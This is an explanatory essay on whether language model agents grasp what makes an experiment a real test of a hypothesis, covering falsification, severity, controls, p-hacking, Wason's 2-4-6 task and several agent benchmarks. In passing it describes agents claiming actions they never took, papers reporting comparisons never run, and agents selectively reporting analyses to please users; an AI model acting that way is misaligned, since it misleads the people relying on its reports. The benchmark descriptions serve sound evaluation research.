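# Do language model agents understand what counts as a test of a hypothesis?

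## What makes an observation a test of a hypothesis

Language model agents are computer programs in which a large language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses each step of a long task. Researchers now use them to propose hypotheses, write and run the code for experiments, analyse the data and draft the paper. This process can produce a well-written paper even when none of its experiments tested anything, so it matters whether agents understand the logic of testing. An experiment tests a hypothesis only if the result could have gone against it, the design rules out other explanations, and nobody chose the analysis because of the result it gave. Philosophers and statisticians worked out most of this logic long before agents existed, and they still disagree about parts of it.

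An agent is a language model that acts in a loop in which it calls a tool, such as a code interpreter, reads the result and decides what to do next. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the loop. A trace is the full record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations in one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together, so either may be responsible for a badly designed experiment. The guide also distinguishes an agent's closing message from the actual outcome. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Similarly, a research paper can describe a comparison that the agent never ran, and a reader needs the trace to find out.

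### Falsification and severity

A hypothesis is a claim about the world that may be wrong. A prediction is what someone should observe if the hypothesis is true, and a rival hypothesis is a different claim that would explain the same observation. Suppose a researcher adds a new trick to the training of a small language model, finds that the model now solves more maths problems, and concludes that the trick works. The trick also made the training run longer, and longer training often raises accuracy by itself, so a rival hypothesis is that the extra training caused the gain. Both hypotheses predict the gain, so observing it does little to show which is true. A discriminating test is an experiment whose expected result depends on which of two rival hypotheses is true. People can easily skip such a test and collect only cases that fit their hypothesis, as many do in the psychologist Peter Wason's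 task of guessing a hidden number rule.

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could contradict it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which even a thousand white swans cannot prove. Rejecting a hypothesis because a result contradicts its prediction is called falsification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives Arthur Eddington's observation of the 1919 solar eclipse as Popper's model case. Einstein's and Newton's theories predicted different shifts in starlight passing the sun, so the result had to contradict at least one of them. Popper contrasted this with psychoanalysis, which no behaviour could count against. It could explain both a man who drowns a child (repression) and a man who dives in to save one (sublimation).

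The main objection, known as the Duhem–Quine thesis, is that no hypothesis yields a prediction on its own. It needs auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work, that nobody made a mistake, and that no unknown object interferes. When the prediction fails, we can infer that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers saw Uranus depart from the orbit predicted by Newton's laws. They kept the laws, supposed that there was an unseen planet, calculated where it must be, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, but in that case Newton's theory was wrong. Popper accepted that a hypothesis can be rescued by adding a new assumption, but he considered this legitimate only if the assumption yields new predictions that could fail, as the unseen planet did. Otherwise the rescue is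 ad hoc. Agents often meet this problem. If the training trick produces no gain, the hypothesis may be false, or the code may contain a bug. An agent that blames a bug should be able to predict what the repaired code will show.

Popper also denied that surviving a test gives any reason to think a theory true. Critics such as Wesley Salmon therefore asked why anyone should rely on well-tested theories to predict the future. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo gives survival more weight if the test was hard to survive. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2026) requires that data supporting a hypothesis agree with it, and that the hypothesis would, with high probability, not have passed so well if it were false. She calls this property severity.

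A numerical example of hers, which van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, work through, shows how the idea behaves. A plant discharges cooling water that should average about 150 degrees Fahrenheit; 153 would be an emergency. An engineer takes 100 readings. Averages of 100 readings scatter around the true mean with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and this one comes out at 152. Consider the claim that the true mean is above 150. If it were exactly 150, the average would have come out below 152 about 97.7% of the time, so the claim has passed a severe test. For the claim that the mean is above 153, the calculation is

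P(average ≤ 152, if the true mean is 153) ≈ 0.16.

The severity is 0.16, so the data are not a good reason to declare an emergency. The same readings support the modest claim but barely test the alarming one.

Van Dongen and colleagues object that nobody can say how stringent a test is without naming the alternative. A single white swan is decisive for "90% of swans are white" if the alternative is that all swans are black, but a large sample is needed if the alternative is that fewer than 80% are white. They also complain that Mayo's definition gives no credit for specific predictions. A forecast of rain on the third, fourth and seventh of a 30-day month picks out one of 4,060 possible sets of three wet days, so it deserves more credit when it comes true than a forecast of three wet days. Mayo replies that comparing a hypothesis with one chosen rival can make it look better than it is. If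 30% of the swans in a sample are white, "90% are white" beats "all are black" by an unlimited margin but is still a bad hypothesis. Researchers can act on both points by naming the rival and then checking whether they have left out others.

### One training trick, worked through

The likelihood ratio measures how well a result discriminates between two hypotheses. It is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

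In the training trick example, the researcher might start with even odds between "the trick works" and "longer training alone explains the gain". If a gain has probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second, the ratio of the two is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Observing a gain then raises the probability that the trick works from 50% to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, so the researcher learns almost nothing from the training run.

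Now she trains a second model for equally long without the trick and checks whether the first model outperforms it. If the trick works, the probability of a gain is still 0.9. If only the longer training helped, both models benefited from it, and the probability of a gain by chance is only 0.1. The ratio of these probabilities is 9, so seeing a gain raises the probability that the trick works to 90%.

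| The model with the trick is compared with | Gain, if the trick works | Gain, if longer training explains it | Likelihood ratio of a gain | Probability that the trick works, after a gain | The same, after no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old model, trained for less time | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| a model without the trick, trained equally long | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% | 10% |

The last column matters as much as the one before it, because with the better comparison a disappointing result would have lowered the hypothesis's probability to 10%. The researcher therefore risked having to give up the hypothesis. The 90% depends on there being only two candidate explanations, so Mayo's worry applies here too. A lucky random starting point, or more careful tuning of the new model's settings, would also produce a gain over the run of equal length.

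The second model is a control, a comparison condition that differs only in the factor under study. Training time was a confound, a factor that varies along with the one under study and could explain the result.

A control can show that an obvious interpretation of a result is wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens the attempts that earn a reward. If accuracy rises after correct answers are rewarded, this suggests that the rewards taught the model something about being correct. Researchers can test that interpretation by comparing the rise with the one produced by random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a case where correct rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4, so most of the gain did not depend on the rewards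 being correct.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems in its earlier training. It reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, or harmed it. It also reports that the usual chat formatting lowers the Qwen model's score before training with rewards, so part of any gain may be recovery from an artificially low starting score. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an experiment on a version of OLMo-2 in which the training prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem but had random tokens in place of the question, and a coin toss decided each reward. Accuracy on held-out problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The paper's explanation is that the model could already do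 the task and random updates sometimes made the ability easier to use. The question remains open, but a rise in accuracy alone cannot show that correct rewards caused it.

A baseline is an existing or simple method, run properly, that a new method must beat. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined claims that new optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training, were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Tuning one AdamW setting, the learning rate, in a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model made AdamW itself up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no new optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times. The new optimizers were still faster, but a large part of their reported advantage came from comparison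 with a poorly tuned AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) recommends putting comparable effort into tuning every method, and adds that a comparison can also favor the baseline if the new optimizer is run with AdamW's settings.

Held-out data are data that a researcher sets aside and uses only once, to evaluate a final choice. Suppose the researcher tried twenty versions of her trick and kept the one with the best score. Some of that score is luck, because picking the highest score favors versions that happened to get lucky. Testing the chosen version on a fresh set of problems removes this bias, unless she chooses again after seeing the new score. Contamination also spoils held-out data, because the model has already seen the answers even if the researcher has not.

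A tautological check would pass whether or not the claim is true. If an agent writes a script to confirm that the accuracy printed in its paper equals the accuracy in its results file, the script may catch a typing error, but it doesn't test whether the trick works. It passes with probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a 50% probability that the trick works stays at 50%. Mayo's framework has a broader rule called weak severity. As *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) words it, a hypothesis is not warranted if the test would probably have passed it "even if it were false". The comparison with the shorter training run also fails by that rule. It could have gone against the trick, but even if the trick didn't work, the difference in training length would have favoured it eight times in ten.

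### P-values, and analyses chosen after the fact

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if there is no effect. For the cooling water, an average of 152 or more has a probability of about 0.023 when the true mean is 150. The 0.023 is not the probability that the mean is 150. By convention, many fields call a p-value below 0.05 significant. A p-value is valid only if nobody chose the analysis by its result. A researcher who runs twenty independent analyses on data with no effect in them has a 64% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Trying several analyses and reporting one because it came out significant is p-hacking, which takes an agent very little time.

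Mayo stresses that the likelihood ratio is the same whether someone stated the hypothesis in advance or built it to fit the data. She cites the statistician George Barnard's remark that there is always a rival hypothesis on which things had to turn out just as they did. Under such a rival, the data have a probability of 1. The 90% for the training trick therefore also assumes that the researcher did not run the comparison ten times and report the best result.

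Researchers therefore distinguish exploratory from confirmatory analysis. Exploratory analysis looks for hypotheses in data, and trying everything is fine. Confirmatory analysis tests one hypothesis that the researcher fixed beforehand, preferably on new data. Preregistration, which means recording the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the data, lets outsiders tell the two apart. Rubin (2025) disputes how much it achieves, because researchers deviate from their plans and each deviation raises the rate of false alarms by an unknown amount. Rubin concludes that preregistration with deviations does not help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense. This argument counts against plans that people can change without disclosing it. Agents have one advantage over a human laboratory here, because a complete trace lists every analysis the agent ran, including the ones it left out of the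 paper.

### Three things "understand" may mean

Asking whether an agent understands all this involves at least three questions, and an agent could do well on one and badly on another.

Understanding what counts as a test may mean recognising a good test when shown one. We could check this by asking a model to judge pairs of experimental designs that differ in a single flaw, such as a missing control. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *What Proves You Wrong* while checking their own benchmark. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of research proposals in which one copy had a spoiled "falsifying result", the outcome that would refute the hypothesis. The model preferred the intact copy in all 40 comparisons when the defect was obvious. With subtler defects, its net preference for the intact copy was 0.54, where 1 would mean preferring it every time. The instructions specified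 what to look for, which makes this a fairly easy form of recognition.

Models can often define a concept that they fail to apply. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven models, including GPT-4o, and 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to classify or produce examples of them. Newer models have since replaced those seven, so the figure is dated, but the finding is still a good reason not to treat an agent's correct explanation of a control as evidence that it will use one.

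Understanding may also mean designing a discriminating test and using it, unprompted. Evidence of this has to come from traces of agents that received a research question and no advice on method. The relevant evidence is whether the agent ran the equally long comparison, chose an experiment on which the rivals disagreed, and changed its mind when the result went against its hypothesis. Wang and colleagues' main experiment comes close to this. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 each read 200 groups of four related papers and wrote a proposal for each group on a form with six fields, one of them for the falsifying result. The models filled it in well enough that falsifiability hardly separated them. It produced a preference in only 33 of 180 judgements and was the sole deciding factor in one. So these models could name a result that would prove them wrong when a form required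 it. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues dropped the requirement to name such a result, and concluded that the requirement makes proposals easier to check but no better. The benchmark does not include running the proposed experiments, so it cannot show whether a model would act on a result that went against its hypothesis.

The third meaning is keeping to the standard when the user wants a positive result. An agent may know that it should report all twenty analyses but report only one because the user asked for something publishable. Testing for this requires giving the same agent the same data twice, once with a neutral request as a control and once with a request that makes clear which answer is welcome, and comparing the reports. Data that contain no effect are especially useful, because any reported effect is then a false positive. A failure here may come from training that rewards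 pleasing the user, in which case better knowledge of statistics would not fix it.

### Why machine-checked proofs do not settle it

AI systems did remarkable mathematics in 2026, which could be taken as a sign that they understand evidence. Much of that work came with formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, normally by software because there are so many steps. Lean is one such program. Xena, a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, records in *FLT* (2026) that an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by a model, and about 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

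Proofs that Lean accepts are strong evidence that language models can reason, but weak evidence about whether they understand what counts as a test, because Lean checks whether each proof is valid. A model can submit a thousand bad proofs before Lean accepts one, and the accepted proof is still valid. But a significant p-value that appears only on the thousandth analysis is very weak evidence for a hypothesis.

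Lean does not check whether the formal statement is the intended one, so someone has to read the statement and compare it with the claim. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, though no proof of it could pass. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. In one paper, on an algebra conjecture open since 1960, the code proves a corollary.

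Most of the work in empirical research is judging what would test a hypothesis and whether a test was good enough. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) distinguishes software from the study of nature. A coding agent runs its program against tests, and each failure rules out a wrong candidate. An agent that analyses a fixed set of data can keep changing its statistical model, but without new measurements to rule anything out, the number of plausible explanations tends to grow. An experiment with the right controls would reduce that number, but the agent has no proof checker to determine which experiment that is or whether the one it ran was good enough.

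## Guessing a hidden number rule

A puzzle from psychology isolates one part of testing a hypothesis, choosing a test that can distinguish it from the alternatives. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, or triples, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether the triple fit. Students were supposed to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, they carried on, for up to 45 minutes. The correct rule was "any three numbers in rising order".

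Suppose a student guesses that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and tries 8-10-12. This is a positive test, meaning a case that fits the current hypothesis. The answer is yes, but the guess and the true rule both predict a yes, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Trying 1-2-3 would be a negative test, meaning a case that does not fit the current hypothesis. It would separate the guess from the true rule, because the guess predicts a no and the true rule predicts a yes.

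A negative test can also fail to distinguish the guess from the true rule. The triple 6-4-2 breaks both, so the answer is no whichever is correct. Positive tests can also eliminate other possible rules. One of Wason's students announced that the numbers must add up to twelve, and another that the first two must add up to the third. A yes to 8-10-12 would have refuted both.

Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight triples on average before announcing, while the 22 had tried fewer than four. Wason also divided the number of triples that contradicted a student's stated reasons by the number that agreed with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22, of whom 15 had not tried any contradicting triples. After a rejected announcement, the student's next triple still fit the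 rejected rule in about half of the cases, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

### When a positive test can falsify

Psychologists came to call this behaviour confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that the term runs together two ways of seeking disconfirmation. One is to try cases that you predict will not fit. The other is to try the cases most likely to prove you wrong. In Wason's puzzle these coincide, because the obvious guesses are all narrower than the rule. With a different rule they come apart, as the guess "rising by two" shows:

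| True rule | The guess "rising by two" is | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| any rising numbers | too narrow | none exists | 2-4-7 gets a yes |
| consecutive even numbers | too broad | 1-3-5 gets a no | none exists |
| three even numbers | partly overlapping | 1-3-5 gets a no | 4-6-2 gets a yes |
| rising by two | correct | none exists | none exists |

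The guess and the rule must share at least one case here, because 2-4-6 fits both. If they shared none, any positive test would refute the guess.

Wason's records include a case in which the guess and the rule overlapped. One student guessed that neighbouring numbers always differ by the same amount. After Wason rejected this guess, she tried 12-8-4, which fit it, and was told that the sequence broke the rule. This positive test showed her that the guess wrongly allowed falling sequences.

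Klayman and Ha also showed that positive tests are usually the better way to find a counterexample when the thing to be predicted is rare. Suppose that 100 people in 10,000 have a disease, and that a hypothesis about risk factors also picks out 100 people, 50 of whom have it. A researcher who examines the people picked out finds a counterexample half the time. One who examines the other 9,900 finds one of the 50 missed patients about 0.5% of the time. In general, if the hypothesis covers the same share *t* of all cases as the phenomenon does, then

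P(a positive test refutes it) / P(a negative test refutes it) = (1 − *t*) / *t*.

This is 99 in the example and above 1 whenever *t* is below one half. The argument does not justify the approach of Wason's students, because their guesses were too narrow. The rule, "any rising numbers", fits about a sixth of all triples, and a guess such as "rising by two" fits far fewer.

The choice of test also depends on which of the two kinds of error does more harm. An employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should check the applicants judged competent, which is a positive test. A doctor facing a dangerous infectious disease should worry more about patients who tested negative. So a preference for positive tests is not a bias in itself, but it misleads people when their hypothesis is too narrow and they can't learn this from their results.

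### FalsifyBench: games where positive tests rarely help

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) builds games for language models around that situation. It uses word categories instead of numbers, partly because models have very likely read about the 2-4-6 task. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific. If the hidden rule is "animal", the game draws its three starting examples from a narrower category, such as vertebrates. In one game they were a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and *Tarsius glis* (a primate). A model that guesses "vertebrates" and proposes more vertebrates will always get a yes. To find out that the rule is broader, it has to propose animals that aren't vertebrates, such as three insects.

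The model has up to 20 turns. On each turn, it either tests three new items and states its current hypothesis, or guesses the rule. A wrong guess does not end the game. The instructions explain that tests are for gathering information, but do not advise the model to try to refute its hypothesis.

Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of its games, GPT-OSS-120B in 68% and GLM-5 in 58%. These are reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before answering. Among the models without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best at 41%, and the others scored 33% to 35%. Reasoning did not help the smallest models much, as Qwen3.5-9B scored 21% and GPT-5-Nano 12%.

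The share of positive tests varied just as widely. It was 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 24% for GPT-OSS-20B, but between 66% and 82% for the models without reasoning. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between this share and success was −0.78, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Bertolazzi and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 1,200 games. It predicts that the odds of success are about 63 times lower when all tests are positive than when none are. For a typical model, the predicted success rate falls from about 88% to 10%. The pattern also appears within single models. GPT-5.2-Chat, for example, averaged 20% positive tests in the games it won and 50% in those it lost.

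Some of this correlation may come from the quality of the guesses. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter. A model that has run out of sensible hypotheses will probably lose whichever tests it chooses. Results also depended on the rule. GPT-5.2-Chat won every game in which the rule was "animal", but most models won fewer than a third of the games in which it was "artifact", a broad category that includes both churches and guitars.

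Each model refereed its own games in separate calls, so wrong answers from the referee could also have caused failures. A human annotator checked one test answer and one verdict on a guess per game. As referees, most models were right 85% to 95% of the time. In the regression, a referee error lowered the odds of success by about 12%, but the range of uncertainty included no effect. MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-5 and GPT-5-Nano were about equally reliable as referees but won 35%, 58% and 12% of their games. Bad refereeing is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, although the check is rough. It covered only two turns per game, and missing errors on the other turns tends to make a real effect look smaller. The annotator also did not check the referee's labels of tests as positive or negative.

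### Failing to Falsify: number rules, and attempts to change the habit

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) still uses number triples but varies the rules. Its 80 test games use 16 rules, such as "all odd", "descending" and "contains a prime". Each starting triple fits four rules, and each of the four is the hidden rule in one game. The model alternates between stating a guess and testing a triple for up to 45 rounds, and gets feedback on the triples but not on the guesses. A game counts as a success if any stated guess was right, which is lenient because the model does not have to recognise the right answer or stick to it.

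To measure the choice of tests, Jhaveri and colleagues had a second model turn each guess into a short program and ran the program on the triple that followed. They then divided the number of incompatible triples (negative tests) by the number of compatible ones (positive tests). A ratio of 0.25 means one negative test for every four positive ones. They tested eleven configurations, counting three Qwen3 models twice, with reasoning on and off. They also tried two changes to the instructions, both borrowed from research on people. Each cell gives the success rate, with the ratio in brackets:

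| Model | Plain instructions | Dual-Goal | Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| *With reasoning* | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.77) | 78% (0.75) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 58% (0.81) | 59% (0.37) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 60% (0.77) | 61% (0.54) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 50% (0.61) | 46% (0.48) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 58% (0.40) | 48% (0.26) |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 40% (0.55) | 36% (0.35) |
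| *Without reasoning* | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% (0.50) | 10% (0.46) | 36% (0.63) |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% (0.72) | 13% (0.41) | 29% (0.90) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% (0.37) | 20% (0.53) | 38% (0.50) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 14% (0.34) | 16% (0.17) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% (0.35) | 8% (0.57) | 6% (0.30) |

With plain instructions, every model ran more positive tests than negative ones. Configurations with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, both with reasoning and without. But turning reasoning on made Qwen3-32B more successful and lowered its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14, so reasoning must have helped in some other way. All of GPT-4o's successes with plain instructions were opening guesses, made before any test. In the other games, it never found the rule in 45 rounds of testing.

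Most of these ratios are close to the 0.24 of Wason's unsuccessful students and far from the 1.79 of the successful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate of 73% is about the same as the share of students who eventually found the rule (21 of 29). The comparison is loose, because the students played only one game, learned when an announcement was wrong, and their ratios were calculated somewhat differently. Not all models prefer positive tests. GPT-5.2-Chat's 27% in FalsifyBench corresponds to a ratio of about 2.7, higher than that of Wason's successful students.

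Klayman and Ha's analysis also raises a problem for the ratio, in which every positive test counts as a sign of bias. One game starts from −1, −81, −91. If the model guesses "descending" and the hidden rule is "all end with 1", then 9, 5, 2 is a positive test, and the answer "no" refutes the guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues criticise the study for not tracking how each guess relates to the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the issue but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad.

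Dual-Goal gives the model two rules to find, one for triples called DAX, which fit the hidden rule, and one for triples called MED, which do not. Think-in-Opposites instructs the model to pick a feature of the previous example and try a triple with the opposite feature. It also explicitly instructs the model to test triples that contradict its current idea. Among the configurations with reasoning, average success rose from 42% to 57% with Dual-Goal and 55% with Think-in-Opposites. Among those without reasoning, Dual-Goal lowered success by 6 points and Think-in-Opposites raised it by 6, and neither significantly changed the ratio.

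Dual-Goal instructions help people too, but Klayman and Ha report that people given the DAX and MED labels ran even fewer negative tests than usual. These participants treated the labels as two hypotheses and tried cases they expected to fit each one. A triple chosen to fit the MED guess does not fit the DAX guess, so it probably counts as a negative test in the ratio for models. Part of the rise under Dual-Goal may therefore reflect how the tests were counted.

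Jhaveri and colleagues then tried to make the habit permanent by recording the tests that models chose under Think-in-Opposites and training models to produce the same tests under the plain instructions. The training used different rules from those in the test games. Qwen3-32B, trained on its own recordings, improved from 41% to 64%. Qwen3-8B, also trained on its own recordings, improved from 21% to 35%, just short of statistical significance. When trained on the larger model's recordings instead, Qwen3-8B reached 59%. In a control, it reached 44% after training on recordings of the larger model under the plain instructions, so about half of the improvement came from copying a stronger model rather than from Think-in-Opposites.

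The effects only partly carried over to other tasks. In the Blicket test, designed for research on children, a player places objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on and by what rule. The Think-in-Opposites instruction raised success on this test by an average of 9 points for models with reasoning and made no difference for the rest. After training on number games, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57% to 77% without the instruction. The trained versions of Qwen3-8B gained only 2 to 6 points, which could be due to chance.

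The last transfer task was competition mathematics, with up to five retries after a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems with the training and 33% without it. On a harder set, Beyond AIME, it solved 40% with the training and 30% without it. Qwen3-32B's gains were small and not significant. Because someone else tells the model that its answer is wrong, the task tests whether it can give up a failed approach, which is easier than designing a test that could expose the failure. The experiment also had no control model trained on recordings made under plain instructions, so the number games may have helped for reasons unrelated to thinking in opposites.

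In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people guess the rule "all even" from triples of numbers that a chatbot supplied. Only 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 with its default behaviour found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random triples that fit it. The default group also became slightly more confident. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the result shows only that the examples the chatbot chose itself were less helpful than random ones.

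### Could fame or training data explain the results?

Wason's puzzle is famous, and a model that recognised it would know both the answer and the lesson, which is to try examples that could prove a guess wrong. That should improve its results, so the puzzle's fame is a poor explanation for failure. The answer, rising order, was no use in *Failing to Falsify* because no test game had that rule, but the lesson would have helped. The instructions followed Wason's wording closely enough to bring that lesson to mind, yet the models still mostly ran positive tests, much as older models defined concepts correctly but failed to apply them.

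Training data could have a less direct effect by making a model more likely to generate some rules than others. A model would then fail because it never generated the right rule, however well it chose its tests. Wason raised a similar possibility about his students, who might have expected a single clever answer because they were used to number-series puzzles.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested this by giving three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules and telling them that all were equally likely. With only four tests and five guesses per game, success under plain instructions rose to between 69% and 79%. Part of that increase is luck, since five different random guesses from twelve rules would include the right one 42% of the time. Negative testing still correlated with success, but only modestly (0.34). Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, yet Qwen3-14B's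 success did not change and Qwen3-32B's rose by only 2 points. Choosing more negative tests therefore seems to matter much less when the model is given a list that includes the right rule. This suggests that much of the difficulty of the original game is in coming up with hypotheses.

### What the game has to do with research

Wason described the puzzle as a miniature scientific problem in which a triple is an experiment and the yes or no is its result. He compared a negative test to a control. Suppose doctors find that a symptom appears whenever a patient lacks some substance in the blood. They cannot conclude that the symptom reveals the deficit until they have checked for the symptom in people who have the substance. In the training trick example, the control run without the trick is a negative test because the hypothesis predicts no gain there. A researcher who only runs the trick on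 more models never runs a negative test, like someone who only proposes triples such as 8-10-12 that fit their guess.

Running the trick on more models can still be the right test of a different claim. Research papers often claim too much, and positive tests expose a hypothesis that is too broad. For example, trying random rewards on a Llama model as well as a Qwen one was a positive test of the claim that random rewards help in general, and the claim failed.

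The game leaves out much of what makes research difficult. Klayman and Ha point out that in such games the feedback contains no errors, exactly one rule is correct, and a nearly correct rule counts as wrong. When they extended their analysis to noisy results, like those of a real laboratory, the advice on which kind of test to choose stayed broadly the same, but neither a yes nor a no was conclusive. Tests in the game are also free, while a training run can cost a great deal. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do research, though a low score is more informative. A model that cannot find a discriminating test when each one takes only three words is unlikely to run one in a laboratory. Agents also show only a weak preference for discriminating experiments when they diagnose simulated organisms, a task closer to real research.

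Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the success rates are probably out of date. FalsifyBench covers newer models than *Failing to Falsify* and found the same link between negative tests and success in a different kind of game. But its starting examples nearly always suggest a guess that is too narrow, so a model could do well by always testing outside its guess, without understanding why that works. The same habit would fail when the guess is too broad. To distinguish understanding from habit, researchers would have to mix games that suggest too narrow a guess with games that suggest too broad a one, without telling the model which is which, and check whether it changes its tests accordingly. That would also be a fairer test of Think-in-Opposites and of the more elaborate procedures that some researchers impose on research agents.

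## Diagnosing faults in invented organisms

In a number puzzle, it is easy to work out what a hypothesis predicts. If the rule is "rising by two", then 8-10-12 gets a yes. In research this can be the hardest step, because a hypothesis usually concerns one part of a system whose other parts also affect the result. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave each language model agent such a system, a simulated organism with one hidden fault. The agent had to find the fault by experiment and then repair the organism. The researchers knew exactly how each organism worked, so they could calculate what any experiment would show under any possible fault and compare that with what the agent did.

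### How the organisms work

The organisms come from a simulator that Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *LUCA*, describe separately. Each one has 20 genes, three external signals and three measured traits. The genes raise or lower one another's activity, which runs from 0 to 1. The simulator updates the activity *s* of each gene *i* again and again until the values settle:

s_i ← σ(β(Σ_j w_ij s_j + c_i + b_i)) + noise

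Here w_ij is how strongly gene *j* raises or lowers gene *i*, c_i is the input from any active signals, and b_i is a constant for that gene. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply it does so. Because of σ, the effect of changing two genes together is generally not the sum of their separate effects. The genes have names like G008, and the traits have made-up names such as "adaptation-score", so an agent cannot look them up.

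The fault is either a gene stuck at high or low activity, or a signal that is permanently on. It pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. In each experiment, the agent can block a gene, boost it to its maximum, dampen it, switch on a signal, or combine several of these changes. It then sees the three resulting traits. The agent can run up to 31 experiments, eleven more than it needs to try every gene once.

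The agent must submit its diagnosis before trying any repair, and cannot change it afterwards. Otherwise it could try repairs until one worked and then name the repaired gene as the cause. Seven models each worked on 60 faulty organisms, 20 at each of three levels of difficulty, for a total of 420 sessions.

### Successful repairs, wrong diagnoses

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. In the table, the repair score is the average share of abnormal traits that returned to their healthy range. The diagnosis score gives half credit for naming the right gene or signal but the wrong type of fault.

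| Agent, on 20 medium organisms | Repair | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| *Simple programs* | | |
| Heuristic (blocks each gene once, adds up the effects) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| CausalSweep (blocks and boosts every gene, knows the formula) | 0.65 | 0.10 |
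| Random | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| No intervention | 0.15 | – |

With only 20 organisms, most diagnosis scores are uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so the order of the models means little. The gap between repair and diagnosis is much clearer, at least for the four models that repaired nearly everything.

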